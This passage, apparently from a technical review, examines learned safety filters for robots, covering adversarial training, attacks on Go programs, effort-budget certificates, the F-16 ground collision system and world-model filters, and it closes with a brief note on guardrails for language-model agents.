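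Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, starting a small share of the training games from positions typical of the ring attack. The program became almost immune to the original attacker, but new attackers still beat it. One won 91 per cent of games with a trick unrelated to the ring attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, although this worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. Another used a larger ring and won 56 per cent of games against a later version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

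In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. The last attacker, trained with about a quarter of KataGo's total computation, still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. A separately trained attacker, using less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computation, won 81 per cent at 512 steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the repeated training had made attacks harder.

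For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program played at a professional level but lost 78 per cent of games to an adapted ring attack. They conclude that defending against any fixed attack is easy, but none of the three defences stopped an attacker that could keep learning.

Go and robotics are only partly comparable. A Go opponent controls half the moves, while D restricts how hard the adversary can push a robot. Wind and rough ground don't adapt to exploit a robot's weaknesses, and an attacker who could train against a copy of the filter would be more of a security problem than an ordinary safety problem. But a worst-case guarantee must also hold against clever attacks, and the Go results show that excellent performance against familiar opponents is weak evidence that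 it does.

### How far the remedies go

The leaderboard in ISAACS keeps old adversaries in training so that the fallback policy can't forget how to beat them. The nine rounds in Go had a similar effect, since the defender's training data still included games from all earlier rounds. The defender could still beat the old attacks, but it lost to new ones. A leaderboard can only preserve attacks that training has already found. Tseng and colleagues still see promise in methods that train a whole population of strategies, because greater variety might expose weaknesses such as the ring attack during training.

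A gameplay filter could also use more of the leaderboard at runtime by playing one match against each of several stored adversaries and approving an action only if the robot wins them all. Adding matches can prevent wrong approvals without creating new ones. However, it takes more computation, and the filter would still miss any attack that none of the stored adversaries finds.

Better training methods sometimes produce stronger adversaries. In the *MAGICS* pendulum tournament, Wang and colleagues used three training methods, two of which let the adversary learn faster than the controller. The table shows the percentage of games the controller won when all three methods used soft actor-critic, so a lower number means a stronger adversary.

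| Controller | MAGICS adversary | Adversary from MAGICS without the critic's lead | Adversary trained at equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 66.5 | 63.3 | 80.8 |
| MAGICS without the critic's lead | 51.5 | 57.5 | 83.0 |
| Equal learning rates | 61.3 | 60.3 | 80.3 |

The adversaries that learned faster were stronger, winning 34 to 49 per cent of games, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for the one trained at equal rates. This supports letting the adversary learn faster. The pattern did not hold with A2C, the other learning algorithm in the study, where the MAGICS adversary was the weakest of the three against two of the three controllers.

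Even the stronger adversaries weren't the worst case. With A2C, the MAGICS controller won 78.8 per cent of games against its own adversary but only 67.4 per cent against the one trained without the critic as leader. A filter that relied on the controller's own adversary would have overestimated the controller's worst-case win rate by more than 11 percentage points. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only local convergence.

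Oh and colleagues' best-response training prepares the adversary for unfamiliar actions, but its guarantee is also local. On the simulated four-legged robot, the filter achieved its perfect score only against its own adversary.

The pendulum test was more demanding because it used the worst disturbance for the finished filter, computed on a grid. The pendulum stayed upright in all 20 runs, but two other filters passed the same test, and one of them used a hand-made barrier function that isn't valid under the pendulum's control limits. Twenty runs were evidently too few to show that a filter lacked a valid guarantee.

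The robust rollout by Hsu and colleagues needs no adversary at runtime. It closes the false-safe gap if its tube includes the full error of the linear approximation, but this makes the filter stricter.

Nguyen and colleagues keep the learned adversary but acknowledge the risk. They say that, until stronger theory exists, their filter is "not a method that should be placed in sole charge" where a catastrophic failure would be unacceptable. They also suggest that its success in physical tests may reflect useful properties that nobody has yet proved. The stress test makes this doubtful for attacks in general, though the filter may well have such properties against the pushes a robot ordinarily meets.

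### What would settle the question

The most useful result would be a bound on how far the learned adversary can be from the worst case. Suppose engineers could prove that

A − W ≤ ε

for every state and action the filter might check. The filter could then approve an action only if A ≥ ε, which would guarantee that W is zero or more. In the braking example, the difference is 2 metres. A filter that required the simulated car to stop at least 2 metres from the wall would reject the acceleration, even though its adversary never learned to weaken the brakes below 4.6 m/s². The bound would have to be fairly tight, because a large ε would block many safe actions. Neither the convergence theorem for MAGICS nor the guarantee of Oh and colleagues supplies a value for ε.

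Without such a bound, researchers can still show that some actions are unsafe and others are safe. If any attacker defeats an action within D, the action is unsafe with that fallback policy. If a complete tube does not touch the failure set, the action is safe as long as the robot then follows the tube's tracking controller. The remaining actions are undecided. Researchers could count them for the race car today. For a robot with 36 variables, they would first need tubes narrow enough to show that a useful share of its actions are safe.

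Exact solutions could also show how the gap changes with the size of the problem. The 12 per cent comes from one car with five state variables, so it gives no trend. Current grid methods could repeat the measurement on machines with three, four and six variables. If the share of missed failures rose steeply, relying on a single adversary for a walking robot would be hard to justify. A flat trend would be encouraging, but extending it from six variables to 36 would still be a guess. Faster exact methods that could handle eight or ten variables would make that guess less uncertain.

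## What worst-case caution costs

Designers can compensate for a weak adversary by requiring a wider margin, enlarging D or enclosing every disturbance in a tube. Each of these makes the filter stricter. A stricter filter overrides actions that would have done no harm, the machine does its task more slowly or not at all, and the checks take up computing time. These effects don't always increase together. For example, frequent small corrections may hardly slow a robot down, but a single needless stop in the wrong place can end a delivery.

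### Override rates and walking times

In the S40 trials, the robot fell less often with the simulated match than with the critic. Nguyen and colleagues also recorded how often each filter intervened and how long the robot took to reach its goal. The table gives averages over the runs without a fall.

| Test | Measure | Simulated match | Critic | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tugging | Intervention rate (%) | 17 | 10 | – |
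| Tugging | Time to goal (s) | 26.3 | 26.8 | no safe run |
| Irregular terrain | Intervention rate (%) | 19 | 22 | – |
| Irregular terrain | Time to goal (s) | 41.2 | 33.5 | 16.4 |

When the robot was tugged, the match intervened more often than the critic, but the robot arrived at about the same time with either filter. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the match doesn't interfere disproportionately with the task, which is fair as a comparison with the critic. But compared with no filter, the robot took 2.5 times as long on irregular terrain with the match and twice as long with the critic. The true slowdown may be smaller, because the match's average includes all ten crossings, while the unfiltered average leaves out the five in which the robot fell, and those may have been the slow and difficult ones.

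The intervention rates don't show how many interventions were needless. Finding out would require the exact safe set, which nobody can compute for a robot with 36 state variables. For the simulated race car, Nguyen and colleagues report that the robust rollout overrode the driving program five times as often as the exact filter. In *ISAACS*, Hsu and colleagues plot the override rates without stating a ratio and call the extra caution moderate. The robust rollout and the exact filter both guard against the worst disturbance in D, so the fivefold difference comes from the looseness of the tube, not from the worst-case standard itself.

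### Small corrections made early

Counting interventions ignores their size. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, instead add up the squared differences between the proposed commands and the ones the filter applies. They studied a simulated drone flying past two spherical obstacles. A conventional CBF filter makes the smallest acceptable correction at each step, so it doesn't intervene while the proposed command is still acceptable. By the time it has to act, the drone may be moving fast and close to an obstacle, which requires large corrections.

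The filter uses a neural network to estimate how much correction is still to come, and it steers away early when doing so reduces the total correction. It must still satisfy the control barrier function (CBF) condition, so if the dynamics model is accurate, an error in the network can waste effort but can't cause a collision. The table gives averages over 100 test flights.

| Filter | Total correction | Computing time per step (ms) |
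|---|---|---|
| Conventional CBF | 200.5 | 0.3 |
| CBF with learned estimate | 101.3 | 3.3 |
| CBF with a 15-step plan | 83.8 | 25.0 |

The drone reached its goal safely in every run. The test was easy, with no disturbances and the same two obstacles in training and testing. Even so, it shows that a filter can change a task policy's behaviour less overall by intervening earlier, so a high intervention rate isn't necessarily a defect. The rate is a better measure of how much the filters changed behaviour on the S40, because both filters there replaced the task policy completely whenever they intervened.

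### What a shorter horizon costs

As Nguyen and colleagues shortened the simulated match, the filter with the reach-avoid test kept the robot safe even at ten steps, or a tenth of a second, but it intervened more often. With a test that only required the robot to avoid failure, the robot fell more often instead.

The two tests differ in how they treat a match that runs out of time. A robot in mid-stride can rarely settle into a low, nearly motionless stance within a tenth of a second, so most short matches end undecided. The reach-avoid test counts these as failures and hands control to the fallback policy, which is safe but slow. The avoid-only test counts them as successes, so it may react only when the robot is already toppling. Switching controllers that late may also cause a fall that the task policy would have avoided, which would explain why the avoid-only filter did worse than no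 filter at short horizons.

The braking car, which a three-second horizon limited to 10 m/s, shows how the cost grows. If the task policy proposes to hold its speed for half a second, the car has to stop within what is left of the horizon. With the weakest brakes, this limits its speed to

4 × (horizon − 0.5) m/s

Even on an empty road, the filter limits the vehicle to 14 m/s with a four-second horizon and 6 m/s with a two-second one. With the reach-avoid test, a shortage of computing time, which shortens the horizon, therefore slows the vehicle without making it less safe. The needless interventions disappear with a long horizon, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

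On the physical robots, the filter had time to simulate all 300 steps. The simulator and the filter ran on a single core of a 3 GHz laptop processor, and each robot requested a decision about 3.5 times a second. If a request took the whole interval of 0.29 seconds, and the wireless link accounted for 70 per cent of it, the computer simulated three seconds of walking in less than a tenth of a second. It is not entirely clear from the published figures how long each decision applied. Each covered ten steps, which would last only 0.1 seconds at a hundredth of a second per step, but the requests were about 0.29 seconds apart.

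Nguyen and colleagues estimate that the whole process would take about as long or less on a second computer carried by the Go2, because it wouldn't need a wireless link, but they didn't test this. A shorter delay would make the filter less cautious. Waiting half a second for an answer added five metres to the clear road that the braking car needed.

### When the declared conditions are too wide

Some of the caution comes from D. Nguyen and colleagues respond to complaints about overcaution by saying that D must be too wide. They add that a worst-case analysis is not inherently stricter than a probabilistic one. The result depends on the set or distribution used.

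This is a good answer when engineers know what to remove from D, for example because service records rule out very weak brakes. It is weaker when the bound is uncertain, because advice to declare the right conditions doesn't help engineers find them. Suppose a manufacturer has no data on old brakes and must declare a minimum deceleration of either 4 or 3 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car will keep either 12.5 or 16.7 metres free for braking. If the true minimum is 3.5 m/s², the car needs 14.3 metres, so the first choice can cause a crash and the second leaves 2.4 metres more than necessary.

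Independent disturbances cause a different problem. Suppose gusts change a drone's sideways speed by anything from −1 to 1 cm/s at each step. Over 100 steps, the worst case is a change of 100 cm/s. If the gusts are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, the total stays below 20 cm/s in more than 99.9 per cent of flights. The designers can't exclude the worst case by shrinking D, because D limits each gust separately and has to include gusts of 1 cm/s, which do occur. If the gusts have a common cause, such as a steady wind, the worst case is realistic and the filter's caution is justified.

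Treating other people as attackers can leave a machine with no safe action. A car can't pass oncoming traffic on a two-lane road if every approaching driver might swerve into it at the last moment. To exclude such swerves, the designers would have to specify which ones are plausible, which depends more on the driver's intentions and timing than on how far the wheel turns.

*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) tested filters on a robot that had to cross a simulated crowd of five other agents. The robot's top speed was 0.6 m/s and the agents normally moved at 0.9 m/s, so if they could chase it indefinitely, it could never be sure of getting away. Learned worst-case filters protected the robot too little when their disturbance bound was small and restricted it too much when the bound was large.

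The defenders' reply is therefore right in principle, but it assumes that D can exclude the disturbances the designers want to rule out. In most of these filters, D limits the disturbance at each moment separately, so it can't allow brief hard pushes without also allowing sustained ones.

### Counting the effort needed to cause failure

So and colleagues replace the limit on each moment with a limit on the total. Their certificate, the least-effort adversarial potential, is the smallest effort that would make the machine fail from its current state:

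J(x) = min ∫₀ᵀ ℓ(d(t)) dt

The minimum is over all disturbances that bring the machine from x into the failure set at some time T while the fallback policy is in control. The function ℓ gives the effort per second, for example the size of the disturbance. J is zero in the failure set and infinite in states where no disturbance can cause a failure.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 12 metres from the wall, and the fallback policy brakes at 5 m/s². Undisturbed, the car stops after 10 metres. The smallest disturbance that makes it crash is a sudden forward shove at the start, because the added speed then has the most time to add distance. The shove has to raise the speed to √(2 × 5 × 12) = 10.95 m/s, so J is 0.95 m/s. With the wall 15 metres away, J would be 2.25 m/s.

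In the simplest version of the filter, the task policy stays in control while J is above a chosen budget B, and the fallback policy takes over when J is at or below B. So and colleagues prove that a machine starting with J of at least B can't fail under any disturbance whose total effort is less than B. J would be zero at the moment of failure, so if J changes continuously, it must have equalled B at some last moment before that. The fallback policy would have been in control from then on, and by the definition of J, causing a failure from that moment takes an effort of at least B.

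The same argument proves slightly more than the theorem states. The safety guarantee can fail only if the disturbance uses up the entire budget B during a single uninterrupted intervention. A light breeze that uses up B over an hour is harmless as long as J keeps recovering above B between interventions. But a person who leans on the robot throughout one intervention can exceed the budget, even with a gentle push.

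To estimate J for complex machines, So and colleagues train an adversary to cause failure with as little effort as possible. They then train the fallback policy to keep the required effort high, and retrain the adversary against the final policy. They do this training before deployment, so the filter doesn't have to simulate the adversary against the policy at runtime. They acknowledge that the proof applies to the exact J and doesn't automatically extend to the learned estimate.

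In the crowd, the new filter gave a better trade-off between avoiding collisions and crossing than worst-case filters with any of the bounds tested. In another simulation, a car had to get past an obstacle to a goal while noise disturbed its steering. Among filter settings that kept at least 95 per cent of runs safe, the new filter got the car to the goal fastest as the noise increased. It let the car pass close to the obstacle when the car was heading in a safe direction, because turning it back into the obstacle would have taken a lot of effort. Filters based on distance tend to treat such a state as dangerous.

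So and colleagues also tested a physical Go2 robot, which had 30 seconds to walk through four waypoints while a small drone turned toward it at random moments. The new filter had the best safety rate and brought the robot closest to the last waypoint, followed by the learned worst-case filter.

The crowd test's conditions favour the new method because the agents disturbed the robot only briefly, as an effort budget assumes. A stronger test simulated six vehicles that had to swap places without colliding while their controls were delayed. The delay was present throughout the test but absent from training. The new filter again had the best trade-off. The worst-case filter did about as well at moderate delays but much worse at long ones. None of the comparisons included a gameplay filter.

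The filter from So and colleagues still needs a threshold, the budget B, and they ran it and the other filters with 20 different thresholds each. B is easier to interpret than a critic's threshold because it is the amount of pushing the machine can withstand, but designers still have to decide how much is enough.

### Training the task policy with its filter

Task performance also depends on whether the task policy has learned to work with the filter. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues proved that, for a single robot, a perfect filter does not reduce the performance of the best task policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of result to competitive games, where an opponent can exploit a cautious player.

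In the main example for the S2C method, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. S2C first trains a safety filter against an adversary, using MAGICS, and the filter uses a Q-CBF to make its corrections. S2C then trains the task policies by letting them play each other with the filter on, and keeps the same filter at deployment.

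In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Wu and colleagues prove that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. Suppose one player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged, so the player would gain just as much from the same switch in the filtered game, and the two policies would not have been an equilibrium there.

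The theorem therefore implies that no safe opponent can exploit the filtered robot, provided that its policy is an equilibrium policy. An opponent is safe if it takes only actions after which it could still avoid failure whatever the robot did. An opponent willing to risk failure has more options, such as charging at the robot and counting on the filter to make the robot step aside.

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four ways of teaching safety and the task together. One ends a training game at the first violation, another subtracts a penalty for each violation, and the other two, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, limit the expected number of violations. They tested each policy without a filter and with the S2C filter added at deployment, which makes eight baselines. They also used a second game in which one robot attacks a line and the other defends it. The table gives the percentage of games won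 against the other methods.

| Training method | Race, no filter | Race, with filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | – | 76.5 | – | 77.5 |
| End game at violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Penalty | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

In the race, adding the filter changed the baselines' win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, and Wu and colleagues emphasize that it brought no notable gain in competitiveness. The results for attack and defence are more worrying, because three of the four policies got worse, one of them by 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain the race results by saying that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting it. The same problem probably explains the losses in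 attack and defence. *FAITH* reports a similar effect on a driving task, where a policy trained without its filter earned less than half the reward of one trained with it.

These results qualify the idea that engineers can build a filter once and use it with any task policy. Even safety depended on the task policy in attack and defence, where the same filter kept 69 to 77 per cent of the baselines' games free of violations, compared with 88 per cent of S2C's. A perfect filter would have made every policy equally safe. The learned filter was evidently far from perfect, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these robots.

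S2C was also hard to exploit in the race. The strongest of the tested opponents had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate against S2C, compared with 54 to 75 points against the baselines. Some of these opponents had no filter, so S2C also held up against players that the theorem excludes. But nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat S2C, and in the tests of Go programs and of the gameplay filter, attackers trained this way exposed the worst weaknesses.

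Wu and colleagues also had a physical Go2 play attack and defence against a person. With S2C, it achieved its goal in seven of ten rounds in each role, compared with five and six for the best alternative. Ten rounds are too few to show which method is better. The trials are more informative about computing demands, since the robot's own computer ran the task policy and the filter together 50 times a second.

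### How the F-16 avoids needless pull-ups

The US Air Force has faced the problem of needless interventions in a filter that overrides fighter pilots. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (*USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The pilot is the task policy, and the pull-up is the fallback policy.

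The developers of the F-16's collision avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot's mission. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *F-16 collision avoidance system could save lives* describes the goal as adding safety without interfering with pilots or reducing the aircraft's performance. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up whenever the ground was near would be useless to them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, unlike its predecessors, the system relies on a calculated time to impact. A steep dive can therefore trigger it at a height where level flight wouldn't.

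The developers tested for needless interventions as well as missed ones. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes a final flight over Death Valley and the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, made partly to find out whether the aircraft could fly low without "nuisance fly-ups", the Air Force's term for unwarranted activations. The crew also flew manoeuvres that typically precede F-16 crashes, to check that the system still intervened.

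A 2010 project carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers then adjusted the trajectory predictions, the recovery manoeuvres, the altitude buffers and the pilot's interface. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that these changes widened the system's protection and made it less likely to be a nuisance. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) mentions further upgrades.

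The altitude buffer has much the same role as D. A thicker buffer covers larger errors in the map and in the predicted pull-up, but it triggers more interventions in low flight. Better predictions let engineers thin the buffer without reducing protection. This is easier for an aircraft avoiding the ground than for a robot avoiding people, because the ground doesn't move and a single well-tested manoeuvre is usually enough to escape.

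## When the simulator is wrong or missing

The F-16's engineers had a map of the ground and could tune the system's predictions in test flights. Nobody has a comparable model of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, and even a good simulator of a car or a walking robot is wrong in some situations. Filters usually handle small errors by treating them as part of the disturbance. Where no usable simulator exists, researchers train a neural network to serve as one, and the filter then has to account for the network's errors.

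### Model error as a disturbance

Suppose the real machine moves from state x to f*(x, u), where nobody knows f* exactly, and the engineers have a simulator f(x, u, d). The simulator's errors do no harm if

for every state x and action u, some d in D gives f(x, u, d) = f*(x, u)

Every real run is then also a run that the simulator could produce with suitable disturbances. A policy that avoids failure under all disturbances in D therefore also avoids it on the real machine, and engineers don't need to know f*. The braking car's simulator uses a deceleration of 5 m/s², and D covers values from 4 to 6, which includes a damp road that allows only 4.3. Something similar may explain why the S40 robot crossed slopes and mounds safely although its simulator modeled flat ground, since uneven footing may jolt a robot much as a push of up to 50 newtons does.

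The condition has to hold at every step. Suppose the brakes deliver 5 m/s² but take 0.3 seconds to respond. From 10 m/s, the car rolls 3 metres before it begins to slow and needs 13 metres to stop, but the filter's worst case is 12.5 metres. During those 0.3 seconds the deceleration is zero, which is outside D. Extending D down to zero wouldn't help, because the adversary could then switch the brakes off permanently, and the filter would never let the car move.

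A better remedy is to add the brake pressure to the state, so that the simulator can predict the delay. Until then, the pressure is a hidden state, which affects what happens next but doesn't appear in x. A disturbance can sometimes stand in for a hidden state, but this makes the filter more cautious. If a robot arm carries a box of unknown weight, the adversary can make the box heavy at one step and light at the next, so the filter guards against changes in weight that can't happen. A disturbance also can't correct a wrong starting point. If the sensors miss a child behind a parked van, varying the braking strength won't add the child to the simulation.

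D also cannot correct a wrong failure set, because disturbances affect which states the machine reaches but do not change which states count as failures. If a robot arm's failure set contains only collisions, the arm can pick up a bag of sweets by the wrong end, spill them over the table, and still pass every check.

### Learning the simulator from camera images

It is hard to write down a failure set for spilt sweets or a simulator for a soft bag. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy learn the failure set and the simulator from camera recordings, and call the result a latent safety filter.

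It is built on a world model with two parts. An encoder compresses the current images into a latent state z, a list of numbers with no assigned physical meaning. A transition model predicts the next z from the current one and the robot's action. People label the recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to output positive values for safe images and negative ones for failures. This classifier replaces the hand-written margin function.

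The critic and the fallback policy then train entirely on the world model's predictions. Each imagined run starts from a recorded image. For a simulated car, the runs last only 25 steps, because longer ones drift too far from the recordings. The critic learns a discounted safety value as in ISAACS, but an average over the model's predicted next states replaces the adversary. At runtime, the filter predicts one step ahead and hands control to the fallback policy if the predicted state's value is too low.

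Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a physical arm that had to lift an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs, of which 1,000 were random movements and 150 ended in a spill. To get a reliably bad task policy, they trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside. This policy spilt sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilt one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter did not hinder it.

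In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 per cent. With a risk critic like the one Srinivasan and colleagues proposed, trained in the same world model, a block toppled in 28 per cent of runs at one threshold. A stricter threshold reduced this to 22 per cent but left 70 per cent of the tasks unfinished. Each filter was tested in only 50 runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

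The Skittles filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and have different weights. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the transition model had never learned how they move. They acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the model can predict, so the training data must include some spills.

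Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious. When the researchers trained a world model for the simulated car on data without right turns, the model underestimated what the car could do, so the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car. The dangerous gaps are those that hide a hazard, because they can make the filter too permissive.

### Counting the unknown as failure

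*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that has to avoid two areas. The training images never show the car inside one of them, so when the world model predicts a drive into that area, the car disappears and reappears somewhere safe. A critic trained on this prediction learns that driving into the area is harmless.

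Checking whether the predicted state looks unusual doesn't expose the error, because the place where the car turns up is perfectly ordinary. The filter in this study, UNISafe, therefore checks the transition. Several extra networks learn to predict the next latent state, each from different initial weights. They tend to agree about familiar transitions and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. Each outputs a probability distribution, and the filter measures the disagreement as

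u = H(mixture of all predictions) − average H of the single predictions

where H is an entropy, a number that grows as a distribution spreads out. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, because sweets bounce unpredictably, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each network is confident of a different outcome, the mixture is much wider than any single prediction, and u is large. UNISafe counts a transition as a failure when u exceeds a threshold ε, so the margin becomes

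min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The rest of the training stays the same, and the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε using recordings held back from training, so that the filter wrongly flags only a small, chosen share of familiar transitions. This guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions stay below ε and go unflagged, because nobody has a representative sample of them. For a car whose training data contained no failures, the filter recognized 95 per cent of the unsafe states, but 43 per cent when ε was raised by 0.3.

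In a larger simulated test, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The table gives percentages over 1,000 starting positions, and the last column is the average intervention rate.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent safety filter | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
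| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe using total uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

UNISafe failed a third less often than the plain latent filter but intervened five times as often. The version in the last row also treats ordinary randomness as a sign of danger. It failed slightly less often than the standard version but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. The paper, however, credits the standard version with the fewest failures.

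Counting the unknown as failure also keeps the robot away from places it could learn about. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gradually expands the region the filter allows. The robot explores where its model is reliable, the model learns from the new data, and the next filter allows more. On a simulated cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot, this reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods.

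### An adversary inside the world model

UNISafe still averages over the outcomes its model predicts are possible. Suppose a robot has to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. It can't see how much oil is under the egg, so the same tilt may serve the egg neatly or flip it over. The average of the two outcomes can look acceptable even if flipping the egg is a failure.

LUCID, the method in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, brings back the learned adversary. The adversary receives the latent state and the robot's action, and shifts the model's prediction toward failure. The critic again approximates an Isaacs equation:

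V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u, min over p in P(z, u), of E[V(z')] }

Here p is the altered prediction, E is the average over the next states that p allows, and P(z, u) is the set of predictions the adversary may choose from. This set replaces D. An engineer can limit a push in newtons, but nobody knows how large a shift is reasonable for one of a thousand latent numbers. LUCID therefore takes two limits from data. The altered prediction must stay close to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also measures prediction error in the model's training, and the resulting state must resemble states in the training data.

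To set the first limit, the researchers take recordings held back from training and compare each prediction with what the encoder infers once the next image arrives. They note the largest discrepancy in each recording and choose a limit that covers most recordings. For a simulated car that drifts randomly, the limit covers 99 per cent of them. The car has only three state variables, so an exact solution on a grid is possible, and this gives the error rates in the table.

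| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe (%) | Safe states judged unsafe (%) | Runs with a failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 33.7 | 0.0 | 21.8 |
| Worst of ten sampled predictions | 1.7 | 16.2 | 3.4 |
| LUCID | 6.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| LUCID with half the divergence limit | 27.1 | 0.1 | – |
| LUCID with twice the divergence limit | 0.7 | 73.3 | – |
| LUCID without the resemblance limit | 0.0 | 75.9 | – |

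The lower rows show that the adversary's limit is hard to choose, as D was. Halving the limit leaves real dangers out of the simulation, and doubling it adds impossible ones. Calibration produced a good value here, but it used recordings from the same conditions as the test.

In a harder simulated task, an arm had to tip one block onto another without knowing the block's weight or friction. The task policy failed in 54 per cent of runs, both unfiltered and with a filter that averages. LUCID reduced the failure rate to 19 per cent and raised the success rate from 44 to 73 per cent. Without the resemblance limit, the adversary produced blocks that fell in physically impossible ways, and the arm never completed the task.

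A version of this task with fixed weight and friction gives the most direct evidence on model error. Nothing disturbed the blocks, so the only uncertainty came from the cameras' limited view and the model's inaccuracy. LUCID still reduced failures to 18 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the averaging filter. So an adversary can compensate for some errors in the model it acts in.

LUCID cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent on a physical arm serving eggs from spatulas with different surfaces. At runtime, the filter relies on the critic's value instead of simulating a match. The researchers also tested something closer to a gameplay filter. The task policy proposed eight sequences of 16 actions, the world model simulated each one with the adversary, and the robot carried out the one with the best result. This raised the success rate from 35 to 70 per cent, with 20 trials per method.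 But the procedure always carries out one of the eight sequences and has no fallback policy if all of them end badly.

The adversary can only choose among outcomes the model has learned to represent. For example, if no egg tore in the training recordings, the adversary can't produce a torn egg.

### Measuring the model's error while the robot moves

Networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal show this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone. The training data contained no such zone, so UNISafe's networks all predicted the normal speed. Their disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi, the filter with a conformal threshold, also failed because it checks the critic largely against itself.

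The remedy is to compare the prediction with what the cameras show. After each step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state ẑ and the state z inferred from the new image. From these errors it computes a radius q, using the same self-adjusting rule as ACoFi. It then looks for the lowest safety value near the next predicted state:

V̄ = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

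The filter has no trained adversary because it searches for the worst point again at each step. The cap q_max, set from held-out recordings, keeps this search away from meaningless states. In the slippery zone, the errors jump, the search region grows, V̄ drops, and the fallback policy takes over in time. Each decision took about 40 milliseconds on the researchers' GPU, more than twice as long as with the other filters but within the 67 milliseconds between commands.

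Cao and Bansal then tested four filters on a physical arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded movements 480 times. When the arm jerked the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe both prevented many failures, while ACoFi and the plain latent filter prevented few. When the images reached the model ten steps late, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. UNISafe had the fewest failures in a simulated task with artificial prediction errors, but the robot often stalled because the filter classified so many situations as unfamiliar.

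The theorem behind the radius guarantees little at the settings used for the physical arm, so the case for the filter rests on the experiments. With a probability of at least 75 per cent, the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For a run of 100 steps, which lasts just under seven seconds, this bound allows the error to exceed the radius in 62 per cent of the steps.

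The filter also can respond only after it detects an error. If the slippery zone begins a metre from the obstacle, the first large error may come too late. LUCID accounts in advance for variation in the recordings, so the two methods might work well together, but neither study tested the other's filter.

### Guardrails for language-model agents

Developers often surround a large language model with guardrails, programs that screen its inputs or outputs and block those that look harmful. Most judge the text rather than its consequences, and can only refuse harmful outputs. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing can itself be dangerous, for example when an agent stops steering a fast car. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a safety filter with a fallback policy.

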